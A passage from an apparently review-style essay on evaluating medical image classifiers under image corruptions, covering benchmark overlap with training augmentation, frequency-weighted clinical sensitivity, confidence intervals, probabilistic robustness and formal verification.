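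The paper suggests that slice thickness limits the model more than noise does, and that this could inform decisions about reducing patients' radiation dose. It also acknowledges that its simulated noise does not fully reproduce the effect of a real dose reduction. If real low-dose noise lowers sensitivity more, the 4-point loss is an underestimate, and a hospital that lowered its dose because of that figure could miss more nodules than it expected. The difference between 4 and 19 points is large enough that slice thickness may well still matter more, but only tests on real low-dose scans could show how much sensitivity the model loses at a lower dose.

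### Testing fidelity directly

The decisive experiment would test several dozen diagnostic models on both simulated damage and real damage of the same kind and strength, preferably in the same patients, to see whether the models whose performance drops most under simulated damage also drop most under real damage. A brief literature search found no such study in medicine, though one may exist. The skin-lesion study came fairly close, but it tested few models and did not match its artificial changes to the real repeat photographs.

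The natural statistic is the rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two tests. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties it is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

An invented result for five models shows why a study would have to report more than this.

| Model | Points lost, simulated blur | Points lost, real blur |
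|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 15 |
| E | 10 | 20 |

Only B and C change places, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and a hospital could use the simulated test to choose between these models with some confidence. But the average loss is 5.8 points under simulated blur and 11.6 under real blur, so a hospital relying on the simulated test would expect, on average, only half as many extra mistakes as real blur causes. Wang and colleagues may have found something similar with MRI, if they are right that simulation exaggerates performance but still allows fair comparisons.

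Five models would also be too few, because a random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.9 one time in 24. The photograph studies also suggest checking that the correlation holds after allowing for each model's clean accuracy.

Real images for this comparison are usually hard to get. A second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and healthy volunteers who shake their heads in an MRI scanner have no disease for a model to find. But hospitals already repeat many spoiled scans, and Guo and colleagues collected 501 pairs from two hospitals, each with a spoiled and a good scan of the same patient. If the patients' diagnoses are on record, researchers could add simulated movement to the good scans and see whether diagnostic models make the same mistakes on them as on the spoiled ones.

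Tissue slides would be easier still. A laboratory could scan a slide, press a greasy thumb on the glass and scan it again. The tissue and the diagnosis would stay the same, and nobody would need a second biopsy. Researchers could then compare how the real fingerprint affects a model with how simulated ones do, like those in the prostate cancer study.

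## Scores raised by training on the same corruptions

A laboratory with a program that draws greasy fingerprints on slide images can use it to test a finished model, or to alter the training images so that the model learns to ignore fingerprints. The second use is called data augmentation. Developers alter copies of their training images, keep the correct answers, and train on the copies. This takes little work and is often effective, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. But if the same program alters both the training and the test images, a good score shows only that the model can handle that program's fingerprints.

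A network's score on corruptions it was trained on can reveal little about how it handles other damage. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed this early on in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, where they trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. They then trained a network on eight distortions at once and tested it on a kind of noise they had left out. It did well on all eight but got only 11 to 14 percent right on the new noise. Guessing would get about 6 percent right, and a network trained on that noise got over 70 percent.

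Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that training on ImageNet-C's corruptions would lead researchers to overestimate robustness. They supplied four extra corruptions, one per category, for developers to experiment with. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a network trained on one of these, speckle noise, classified 46.4 percent of ImageNet-C images correctly, better than almost all the earlier methods in the comparison. This training was within the rules, but speckle noise is closely related to the noise in the test, so the paper also gives results without the noise category.

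Visual similarity does not reliably show whether training on one corruption will raise a network's score on another. Geirhos and colleagues' network failed on noise that looks much like one of the eight distortions it had trained on.

### Measuring how close training is to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used a network's internal features to measure how close training augmentations are to test corruptions. In their first experiment, on motion blur, none of the augmentations included blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of a picture, which looks rather like blur. Networks trained on these did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes did no better.

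To measure the similarity, they took a network that had trained without special augmentation and used its last hidden layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. For an image change $t$, they calculated how much those numbers move on average,

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list for image $x$. They then drew a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of the changes that an augmentation method $p_a$ can produce, and found the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $p_c$:

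$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance uses the closest sample rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low unless the noise made up almost none of the mixture.

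They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations and tested them on 15 corruptions of small photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave fewer errors. The measure did poorly on brightness. Laugros and colleagues' overlap score serves a similar purpose but requires training a network on each corruption.

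Mintun and colleagues then built a second test for methods that did well on ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 least similar to the originals, and set the strengths so that an ordinary network made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before checking how the augmentation methods performed. In the table, each method's advantage is how many points lower its error is than that of ordinary training.

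| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, new set (%) | Advantage, ImageNet-C | Advantage, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, had nearly the same score on ImageNet-C. On the new set, Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. DeepAugment with AugMix still had the lowest error of the methods tested, so some of its robustness carried over.

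The new set was not simply harder, since five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did between 3.4 points better and 1.1 points worse on it than on the original set. But it has only ten corruptions, and the results depend on which ones are included. If two of them were left out, the error would be 57.3 percent with AutoAugment and 57.2 percent with Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4 percent for ordinary training. One of those two corruptions is a type of noise that resembles the original impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure did not detect the similarity.

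These networks are old, and a brief literature search found no later study that repeated the distance measurements on current ones. Researchers still use the second set, though. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) and *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) test on dissimilar corruptions as well as the standard ones.

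### MedMNIST-C's augmentation experiment

Di Salvo and colleagues released the MedMNIST-C code for training as well as testing. For each training image, the code randomly applies one of the dataset's corruptions or none, with a strength anywhere between severity levels 1 and 5. They used it to train ResNet18, a fairly small network, on each of the 12 datasets, then measured the AUC on the corrupted test images. Without augmentation, the AUC averaged 84.1 out of 100. Training on all of the test's corruption types raised the average by 9.2 points.

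Di Salvo and colleagues knew that this gain might look inflated, so they also ran a stricter test. They sorted the corruptions into five categories: digital faults, noise, blur, colour, and task-specific faults such as air bubbles. They then tested each category in turn after training only on the others, a design known as k-fold cross-validation. The average gain fell to 4.0 points, compared with 3.9 for RandAugment, a generic method that applies random changes without medical knowledge.

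The 9.2-point gain shrank by 5.2 points, or 57 percent, when the network had not trained on the category of corruption used in the test. Leaving out a category also makes the training images less varied, which may account for a little of the loss. On TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 0.9.

Even 4.0 may be too optimistic an estimate for unfamiliar damage, because some corruptions closely resemble ones in other categories. Gamma correction, which lightens or darkens an X-ray, is classed as task-specific, while brightness is classed as colour. Pixelation is classed as digital, but it removes fine detail much as blur does, so a network tested on blur had still trained on something similar.

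Di Salvo and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They regard the held-out result as the unbiased one and point out that their method still has the highest average gain on that measure. They see the 9.2 points as evidence of how useful targeted augmentation can be when it draws on knowledge of the imaging method.

The comparison slightly disadvantages their own method, because RandAugment also changes colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness, and nobody removed those changes when testing it on similar corruptions. The held-out version beat RandAugment on five datasets, lost on six and tied on one. The experiment makes a good case for training on the faults a developer expects, but gives little reason to think that medical corruptions prepare a model for unexpected faults better than generic corruptions do.

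The five networks in the benchmark's main table avoid this problem because they were trained on clean medical images. But a later developer who uses the training tool as intended and then reports a MedMNIST-C score will get an inflated gain, and readers would not be able to tell from the score alone.

### Corruptions already in the training data

A benchmark can also lose its independence from a model's training when the developer never deliberately corrupts any images. Many large models learn from web images, and plenty of those are blurred or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar damage. They easily found images like ImageNet-C's in LAION, a huge public collection. They also measured ImageNet-C as closer to LAION than their new test, which uses six deliberately strange distortions such as mosaics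 and stickers.

Li and colleagues also trained one large model on the test's distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics and from 24.6 to 67.4 percent on stickers, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. They ran this experiment to show that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they advise against training on the distortions for any other purpose. The results also show how much training on a test's distortions can raise a model's score.

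None of this shows how much earlier exposure raised any model's ImageNet-C score. The best models matched or beat people even on the strange distortions, so exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the possibility of exposure casts doubt on Imam and colleagues' assumption that MediMeta-C's corrupted images are unlike anything in the training data. A vision-language model that learned from web images may have seen many blurred or noisy pictures.

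Hospitals can't avoid inflated scores just by adopting Li and colleagues' test. It uses mosaics, which models are unlikely to have trained on, but no X-ray machine produces them, so the test doesn't show how a model handles clinical faults. A medical version would need faults that occur in clinics but are rare in training data.

### Two medical studies

Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in small chest X-rays after applying noise, contrast changes, rotation, tilt or blur to part of the training set. The networks that trained on rotated, tilted or blurred images made significantly fewer errors on such images than ordinary networks did. Altering 20 percent of the training images was enough, which fits Mintun and colleagues' finding about rare examples. However, Chuah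 and colleagues tested each of these networks only on the perturbation it had trained on.

Another test combined several perturbations in one image. Networks trained on each perturbation separately had error rates 9.9 points lower on X-rays and 5.2 points lower on breast ultrasound, but only the combinations were new to them. The controls trained on adversarial noise were the only networks tested on clearly different damage. Under rotation, tilt and blur, they followed the same trend as ordinary networks. Chuah and colleagues used no new clinical data, which they say clinical use would require.

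Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, were more careful about overlap between training and test images. They wanted models to read smartphone photographs of chest X-rays, which doctors in remote areas send to specialists. They trained on X-rays with simulated glare, tilt and moiré (the stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen). They tested only on the real photographs in the CheXphoto collection, leaving out its simulated ones because those resembled the training images.

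Six ordinary networks had an AUC 10 to 14 percent lower on CheXphoto than on the original X-rays. RoMIA improved AUC by 3 to 5 percent and reduced wrong classifications by 22.6 percent on average. Because the CheXphoto photographs are real, this is much better evidence of robustness than another test with simulated glare would have been. Augmentation accounts for only part of the improvement, since RoMIA also trains on 500 X-rays from another source and filters out fine-grained noise before classifying an image.

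The photographs were not a fully independent test, though. Anand and colleagues chose their method of mixing images, and apparently the three transformations, by their results on CheXphoto. They acknowledge that glare, moiré and tilt may have worked best because the test consisted of photographs. They did not report results on unrelated damage, such as blur from a patient's movement, but they suggest testing a broader set of conditions.

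### When training on the corruption is good engineering

If a clinic's photographs have glare, developers should train the model on glare, even if the benchmark also tests for it, because the purpose is to help patients. The best evidence for this comes from tissue slides. Hospitals stain tissue slightly differently, and a model that learns from a few hospitals can mistake a shade of pink for a sign of cancer. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, randomly varied the stain colours during training. On slides from outside the three training hospitals, performance was 90.5 percent, up from 75.3 percent with the best earlier method.

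Gao and colleagues argue that a good augmentation changes the features that mislead the model and preserves those that help it. Stain colour depends on the laboratory, so varying it removes a false clue. The appearance of the cells depends partly on the stage of the cancer, and more aggressive methods that try to erase every difference between hospitals can distort that appearance and destroy real evidence.

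The developer's reply therefore holds only if the clinic produces the fault at about the strengths used in training, the simulation is close enough that the benefit appears on real images, and the training doesn't reduce performance on clean images too much. In Chuah and colleagues' study, altering 20 percent of the training set caused no noticeable loss on clean X-rays, but altering 80 to 100 percent sometimes did. The developer should claim robustness only to the faults covered, and check again when a new scanner or camera brings different ones.

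In a hypothetical example, one model trains on a benchmark's corruptions and gets 90 percent of images right under them, but only 70 percent under other kinds of damage. A second model trains on none of them and gets 82 percent right in both cases. The first model scores 8 points higher on the benchmark, but it does better in a clinic only if more than 60 percent of the damaged images there have the kinds of damage it trained on. A hospital can work out which model would do better on its damaged images only if it knows both of the first model's figures.

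### What developers should disclose

Developers should first list every training augmentation, its range of strengths and the share of images it altered, since altering even a small share can raise the score. If they started from someone else's model, they should also say what they know about its training data.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, is a good example of how to report overlap between training and test corruptions. The researchers trained one version of their classifier with zoom and brightness changes that covered the same ranges as the test, and another without them. The version trained with these changes did better on clean images, but the researchers based their conclusions about robustness on the other one. They also warned that the blur and noise still used in training that version may have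 helped it.

A medical developer can hold out whole families of corruptions from training, as Di Salvo and colleagues did, and report the result for each. This shows how well a training method prepares models for unfamiliar corruptions. But each result comes from a separately trained copy of the model, and the copy on sale will probably have trained on every family, so testing it requires corruptions that its developer has never used.

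An outside party can keep a sealed test set secret until the model is final, so that developers can't fit the model to it. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest dividing the corruptions into sets for training, tuning and final testing, as researchers already do with images. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions, so it is easy to fit a method to them by trial and error. The sealed corruptions also need to differ enough from the rest, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's spare corruptions did not.

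Real images are better still. Anand and colleagues could have used half of the smartphone photographs to choose their transformations and kept the other half for a single final test. For the bedside pneumonia model, a hospital could set aside X-rays that its staff had marked as tilted, blurred or underexposed, and give the developer only the model's results. If the developer keeps retesting after seeing those results, the hospital will need to replace the set.

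## From an average score to the risk for patients

A hospital that has tested a model on its own tilted, blurred and underexposed X-rays still has to combine the separate results into one estimate of how many sick patients the model will find. The estimate depends on how often each fault occurs, which does not affect a corruption score.

### Weighting by frequency

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model detects. If $\mathrm{Se}_c$ is the model's sensitivity under condition $c$, and $p_c$ is the share of diseased patients whose images are in that condition, the expected sensitivity in the clinic is

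$$\mathrm{Se}_{\mathrm{clinic}}=\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{Se}_c.$$

Clean images count as one of the conditions, and the shares add up to 1. A benchmark with $K$ corruptions replaces every $p_c$ with $1/K$ and usually leaves clean images out. Dividing by a baseline network's errors changes these weights, but the changes are unrelated to how often the faults occur.

In an invented example, two models have the same sensitivity on clean images but are robust to different faults. The last two columns show how many of 1,000 diseased patients each model finds.

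| Condition | Share of images (%) | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | .92 | .92 | 736 | 736 |
| Blurred | 15 | .70 | .88 | 105 | 132 |
| Noisy | 1 | .90 | .80 | 9 | 8 |
| Underexposed | 4 | .90 | .75 | 36 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | | 886 | 906 |

A benchmark that averages the three faults equally gives A .833 and B .810, so A ranks higher. But in this clinic, B finds 20 more patients per thousand, because it performs much better under the one fault that is common there.

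Rough frequencies are enough for the hospital to choose between these models. With noise and underexposure unchanged, blur would have to fall from 15 percent of images to below 4 percent for A to do better.

Benchmarks also weight the severity levels equally, so the strength of the blur matters too. Suppose A's .70 is the average of .90, .80, .70, .60 and .50 over the five levels, while B's .88 is the average of .92, .90, .88, .86 and .84. If nine out of ten blurred images in the clinic are at level 1 and the rest at level 2, A's sensitivity under blur is .89 and B's is .918. With the other figures unchanged, A now finds 915 patients and B finds 912.

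### How often images go wrong

Movement in MRI shows how much these frequencies vary. University of Washington researchers examined a week of scans and found significant movement artefacts in 7.5 percent of outpatient examinations and 29.4 percent of inpatient and emergency ones, according to *Your Donations in Action*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. If movement affected models A and B as blur does in the table, and nothing else went wrong, A would find about 904 of 1,000 diseased outpatients and 855 of 1,000 diseased inpatients. B would find about 917 and 908, so its advantage over A would be about four times as large for inpatients as for outpatients.

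Other sites report very different figures. *Quantifying the Financial Savings of Motion Correction* (2020) gives 2.0 percent for brain scans, but it counts single sequences, and an examination usually contains several. *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children* reports pronounced movement artefacts in 40.1 percent of head examinations of children under six, and 56.0 percent for infants. Only one of these 404 examinations was too poor to use, so frequent artefacts do not always mean that many diagnoses are at risk.

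For X-rays, the easiest figures to find are the rates at which staff reject images. *Digital radiography reject analysis* (Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe, 2023) reports 7.86 and 5.91 percent for two departments in New Zealand. *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography* (Ofori‐Manteaw and Amevorwoshie, 2025) reports 16.5 percent at a teaching hospital in Ghana. The Australasian *ACPSEM position paper* gives 6 to 10 percent as appropriate for a typical digital service.

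A benchmark weights its corruptions equally, but radiology departments reject images for some reasons much more often than others. In two New Zealand departments, over three quarters of the rejected images had positioning errors. Patient movement accounted for 5.8 percent of rejects in one department and 10.5 percent in the other, and wrong exposure for 5.0 and 4.1 percent. MediMeta-C has no spatial transformations, so it gives positioning errors, the most common reason, a weight of zero.

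However, a hospital can't copy its reject log into the formula, because the model may never receive the rejected images. The formula should use how often each fault occurs among the images that reach the model, including faults that staff overlooked or decided to tolerate. Likewise, 12.3 percent of 142,668 MRI sequences at the University of Washington were repeats, and some of those presumably replaced a bad scan with a good one.

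Retaking an image doesn't always help. If a patient has a cataract, for example, it will also be in front of the retina in a second photograph. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study from India, human graders could not read the retinal photographs of 50 out of 686 eyes (7.3 percent), and 21 of those 50 eyes had cataracts.

Screening software differs in how it handles unreadable photographs. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated ARDA, which screens for diabetic eye disease. Human graders found 13.1 percent of the photographs ungradable, while ARDA rejected 20.9 percent. Its sensitivity of 97.0 percent for severe disease applies only to gradable photographs. The screening programme refers patients with ungradable photographs to a specialist,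 which is cautious but means that many patients are referred because of a poor photograph.

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system at ten Danish general practices. Experts judged 18.6 percent of the images ungradable, but the software flagged none of them and graded them anyway. It detected 14 of the 19 diseased eyes in the full set and 12 of the 15 that remained when the ungradable images were excluded, so it found only two of the four diseased eyes with ungradable images. These numbers are far too small to estimate how much poor image quality lowers sensitivity.

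The formula also requires frequencies among diseased patients, who may have worse images than others. *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* (Krag, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studied 775 Danish patients with suspected stroke. From its counts, 10.6 percent of patients with an acute ischaemic lesion (damage from a blocked blood vessel) had movement artefacts, compared with 6.1 percent of those without one. Limb weakness was associated with artefacts, which may partly explain the difference. A hospital that used the overall figure of 7.4 percent would underestimate how often movement affects scans of patients with a lesion, which are the scans that determine sensitivity.

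Even the 7.4 percent depends on who reads the scans. Krag and colleagues recorded an artefact only if two readers agreed on it, while individual readers saw artefacts in 11 to 25 percent of the scans they read. A hospital should therefore try several plausible artefact frequencies and see whether its choice of model changes.

### What else an average leaves out

Krag and colleagues also tested a commercial AI tool on the same scans. Its accuracy in detecting bleeding was 88 percent on scans without movement artefacts and 67 percent on scans with them. The accuracy of the radiologists' reports fell from nearly 100 percent to 93 percent. Averaging the tool's two results equally gives 77 percent, but its accuracy over all 775 patients was 87 percent because few scans had artefacts. Most of its mistakes (85 of 104) were on scans without artefacts.

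Movement may not account for the whole drop. The patients with artefacts had an average age of 78, while the manufacturer designed the tool for people aged 15 to 75. The tool may have performed worse on older brains even when the patient lay still.

The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed bleeding. Specificity, the share of people without bleeding whom the tool correctly cleared, fell from 88.0 to 66.7 percent when patients had moved. It is unknown whether the tool also missed more bleeding, because only 12 patients had any and only three of those had moved. For ischaemic lesions, movement made no statistically significant difference to the tool's accuracy. A single movement score for the tool would therefore be misleading for both conditions.

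Scores such as AUC don't depend on the cut-off that turns a model's output into a decision, so they can miss a serious failure. Suppose four patients with pneumonia get outputs of .9, .8, .7 and .6, four without it get .4, .3, .2 and .1, and the model reports pneumonia above .5. Suppose underexposure then multiplies every output by .7. Each sick patient still ranks above each healthy one, so the AUC remains a perfect 1. But the sick patients now have outputs of .63, .56, .49 and .42, and the model misses two of them. MedMNIST-C reports the results of its augmentation experiment as AUCs, so they can't show whether a hospital would have to change its cut-off for damaged images.

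Balanced accuracy uses a cut-off, but it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A model with a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .95 misses 100 patients and raises 475 false alarms. A second model, with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .85, misses 50 and raises 1,425. Both have a balanced accuracy of .875, but the second does less harm only if missing a patient is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be the case for a brain haemorrhage but not for a harmless cyst.

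An ordinary corruption score also doesn't measure calibration, because it counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model was 55 or 99 percent confident. A doctor is more likely to question the less confident answer. If blur makes a model less accurate without making it less confident, its mistakes become harder to catch.

The risk also varies between groups of patients. ARDA rejected the photographs of 32.5 percent of people over 60, compared with 14.9 percent of younger people. Patients whose stroke scans had movement artefacts were 11 years older on average than the rest. A model that performs badly on poor images will therefore tend to do worse for older people, even if it handles equally blurred images from young and old patients in the same way. The hospital can apply the formula to each group separately, using that group's frequencies and sensitivities.

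A hospital should also look at the worst condition separately. If one old bedside machine produces most of its blurred X-rays, model A's sensitivity for patients X-rayed on that machine may be closer to .70 than to .886, which a hospital-wide average would not show.

Benchmarks usually apply one corruption at a time, but real faults often occur together. An underexposed X-ray is also noisier, and a patient in pain may slump as well as move. In the formula, "blurred and underexposed" can be a condition with its own frequency and sensitivity. Testing every pair would be laborious, since 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and with five levels of each corruption that makes 2,625 versions of every image instead of 75. A hospital could test only the few pairs that occur in its own images.

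### Many copies of few patients

Testing a model on many corrupted copies of each image makes the test look larger than it is. A benchmark with 15 corruptions at five levels produces 7,500 results from 100 patients with tumours. If a model got 80 percent of them right and the results were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, would run from about 79 to 81 percent. But a tumour that is hard to see in the clean image will probably be hard to see in all 75 copies, so the true interval is probably wider.

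Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. For $n$ patients with $m$ copies each,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on copies from the same patient. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 7,500 results are worth about 197 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 74 to 86 percent. Doubling the number of corruptions raises the effective size only to 199. Finding another 100 patients would double it.

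*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robot benchmark, shows how much treating repeated trials as independent can understate uncertainty. It pooled 168,000 trials, many of them repeats of the same task. Treating them as independent gave an interval of 0.765 to 0.769 for the success rate. Treating the task as the unit gave 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times as wide.

The usual remedy is to resample patients, as *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) recommends for women who each have several mammograms. A computer draws patients at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test had. It includes all of each patient's images and recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching images to text, does this with photographs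 and their corrupted versions. When comparing two models, it helps to use the same draws for both, because a hard patient then counts against both equally. Even this interval may be unreliable with very few patients. *LIBERO-RIG* acknowledges the same problem with its ten tasks per suite.

Medical imaging papers often omit confidence intervals. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues reviewed the 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing, and found that only one reported them. They could reconstruct approximate intervals for 77 papers, with a median width of 0.03 on the Dice scale. The median gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01. In 65 percent of these papers, the runner-up's average score was inside the best method's interval.

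The winners may still have been better. Two methods tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) took this into account in a follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, and estimated that 86 percent of the conference's classification papers had a more than 5 percent chance of being wrong about which method was best. They had to estimate how often two models succeed on the same images, because the papers did not report it, but the conclusion held for a range of values.

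The median test set in those classification papers had 500 images, and the median improvement in accuracy was 0.01. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of such a small improvement takes at least eight times as many images. Making eight corrupted copies of each of the 500 images would not meet this requirement.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that reliable confidence intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure. Measures that average over classes needed more cases than measures that pool all the patients. Balanced accuracy averages over classes, so a rare disease with a handful of patients can make a whole MedMNIST-C score uncertain. The width of an interval typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times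 as many patients.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of corruptions. Resampling patients shows how the score might change with other patients under the same 15 corruptions, but not how it might change under a different 15. The results of Mintun and colleagues' second test depended heavily on two corruptions, and more test images would not have changed that.

### Estimating the chance of failure

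Probabilistic robustness makes the weights explicit. Someone first states how likely each possible change to an image is. A computer then draws changes at random from that distribution, applies them to the image, and counts how often the model still gives the right answer. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ as

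$$R(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\Pr(\cdot\mid x),\;\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\gamma$ limits its size, and the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 970 out of 1,000 random changes leave the answer right, the estimate is 0.97, and the estimated chance of failure is 3 percent. Testing more random changes makes the estimate for that image more precise but adds no new patients.

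Probabilistic robustness can average over any distribution of corruptions. An ordinary corruption score is a similar average, but with fixed strengths and equal weights. If corruptions are drawn as often as they occur at a hospital, with clean images included, the average over that hospital's diseased patients is the expected clinical sensitivity in the first formula.

Zhang and colleagues tested two convolutional networks on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7 percent of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0 percent under changes in colour saturation, 66.0 percent when the image was out of focus, and 40.2 percent under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more robust to poor focus, at 72.3 percent, but about the same under motion blur, at 40.7 percent.

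These results make a good case against relying on one average, but they don't show that a laboratory would see a 60 percent failure rate on motion-blurred slides. Zhang and colleagues adapted the perturbations from general computer vision and did not base their distribution on laboratory counts. Suppose a network is right 95 percent of the time under mild blur and 35 percent under severe blur. If the two are equally likely, its probabilistic robustness is 65 percent. If 95 percent of the blur is mild, it rises to 92 percent. Because the figure for the same network depends on the distribution, anyone who quotes it should also give the distribution. The study also covers only one dataset and two closely related networks.

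### Proving that an answer cannot change

Testing a model at brightness shifts of 1 and 2 percent could miss a failure at 1.3 percent. Formal verification covers the whole range, because it tries to prove mathematically that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer. For a correctly classified image $x$ with label $y$ and a set of altered images $S(x)$, the claim is

$$\forall x'\in S(x):\quad f(x')=y.$$

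A verifier can prove the claim, find a counterexample, or run out of time. One approach turns the network's arithmetic into a system of constraints and searches for an altered image that the network classifies differently. Another calculates, layer by layer, limits on how far each class's score could move. If those limits keep the correct class's score above the others, the answer cannot change.

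In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam applied a verifier of each kind to small networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. They used two sets of changes, one in which each pixel could become lighter or darker independently, up to a limit, and one in which all pixels shifted by the same amount, which roughly models a change in exposure or lighting.

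The 640 checks used 20 images per configuration. According to the text, 416 ended in a proof, 145 in a counterexample, and 79 without a decision. The comparison of the two verifiers gives slightly different counts (406, 160 and 74), but the overall result is the same. The verifiers never contradicted each other when both reached a decision.

For one of the X-ray networks, the checks found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and only 1 under independent pixel changes. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, but most of the difference is probably due to the wider range they allowed for brightness. Brightness could shift by up to 5 or 10 steps on a scale of 255, while the X-ray pixels could change by only up to 3 or 5. A uniform shift of 5 steps is also one of the possible pixel changes of up to 5 steps, so ruling out failures for all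 those pixel changes also rules them out for the brightness shift.

The counterexamples are still useful, because a shift of 10 steps is less than 4 percent of the brightness scale. The proofs are harder to apply to a clinic. The images were only 28 pixels square, and the networks misclassified about a sixth of the clean X-rays, so a proof that an answer is stable applies only where the answer was already right. Each proof also covers only one image. Even if all 20 images in a configuration had passed, images from up to 14 percent of similar patients could fail, at the 95 percent confidence level.

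Large networks are often too complex for these verifiers, but a method called randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for them. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change smaller than a certified radius $R$ can alter it:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower limit on the chance of the winning answer, $p_B$ is an upper limit on the chance of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts probabilities into positions on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

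In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues adapted medical vision-language models to this method by teaching them short text prompts that work well with noisy images. On one set of bowel tissue images, the model certified the right answer for 81.0 percent of images at a radius of 0.25 and 45.6 percent at 1.5. The larger radius required so much noise that accuracy on the original images fell from 82.0 to 54.0 percent.

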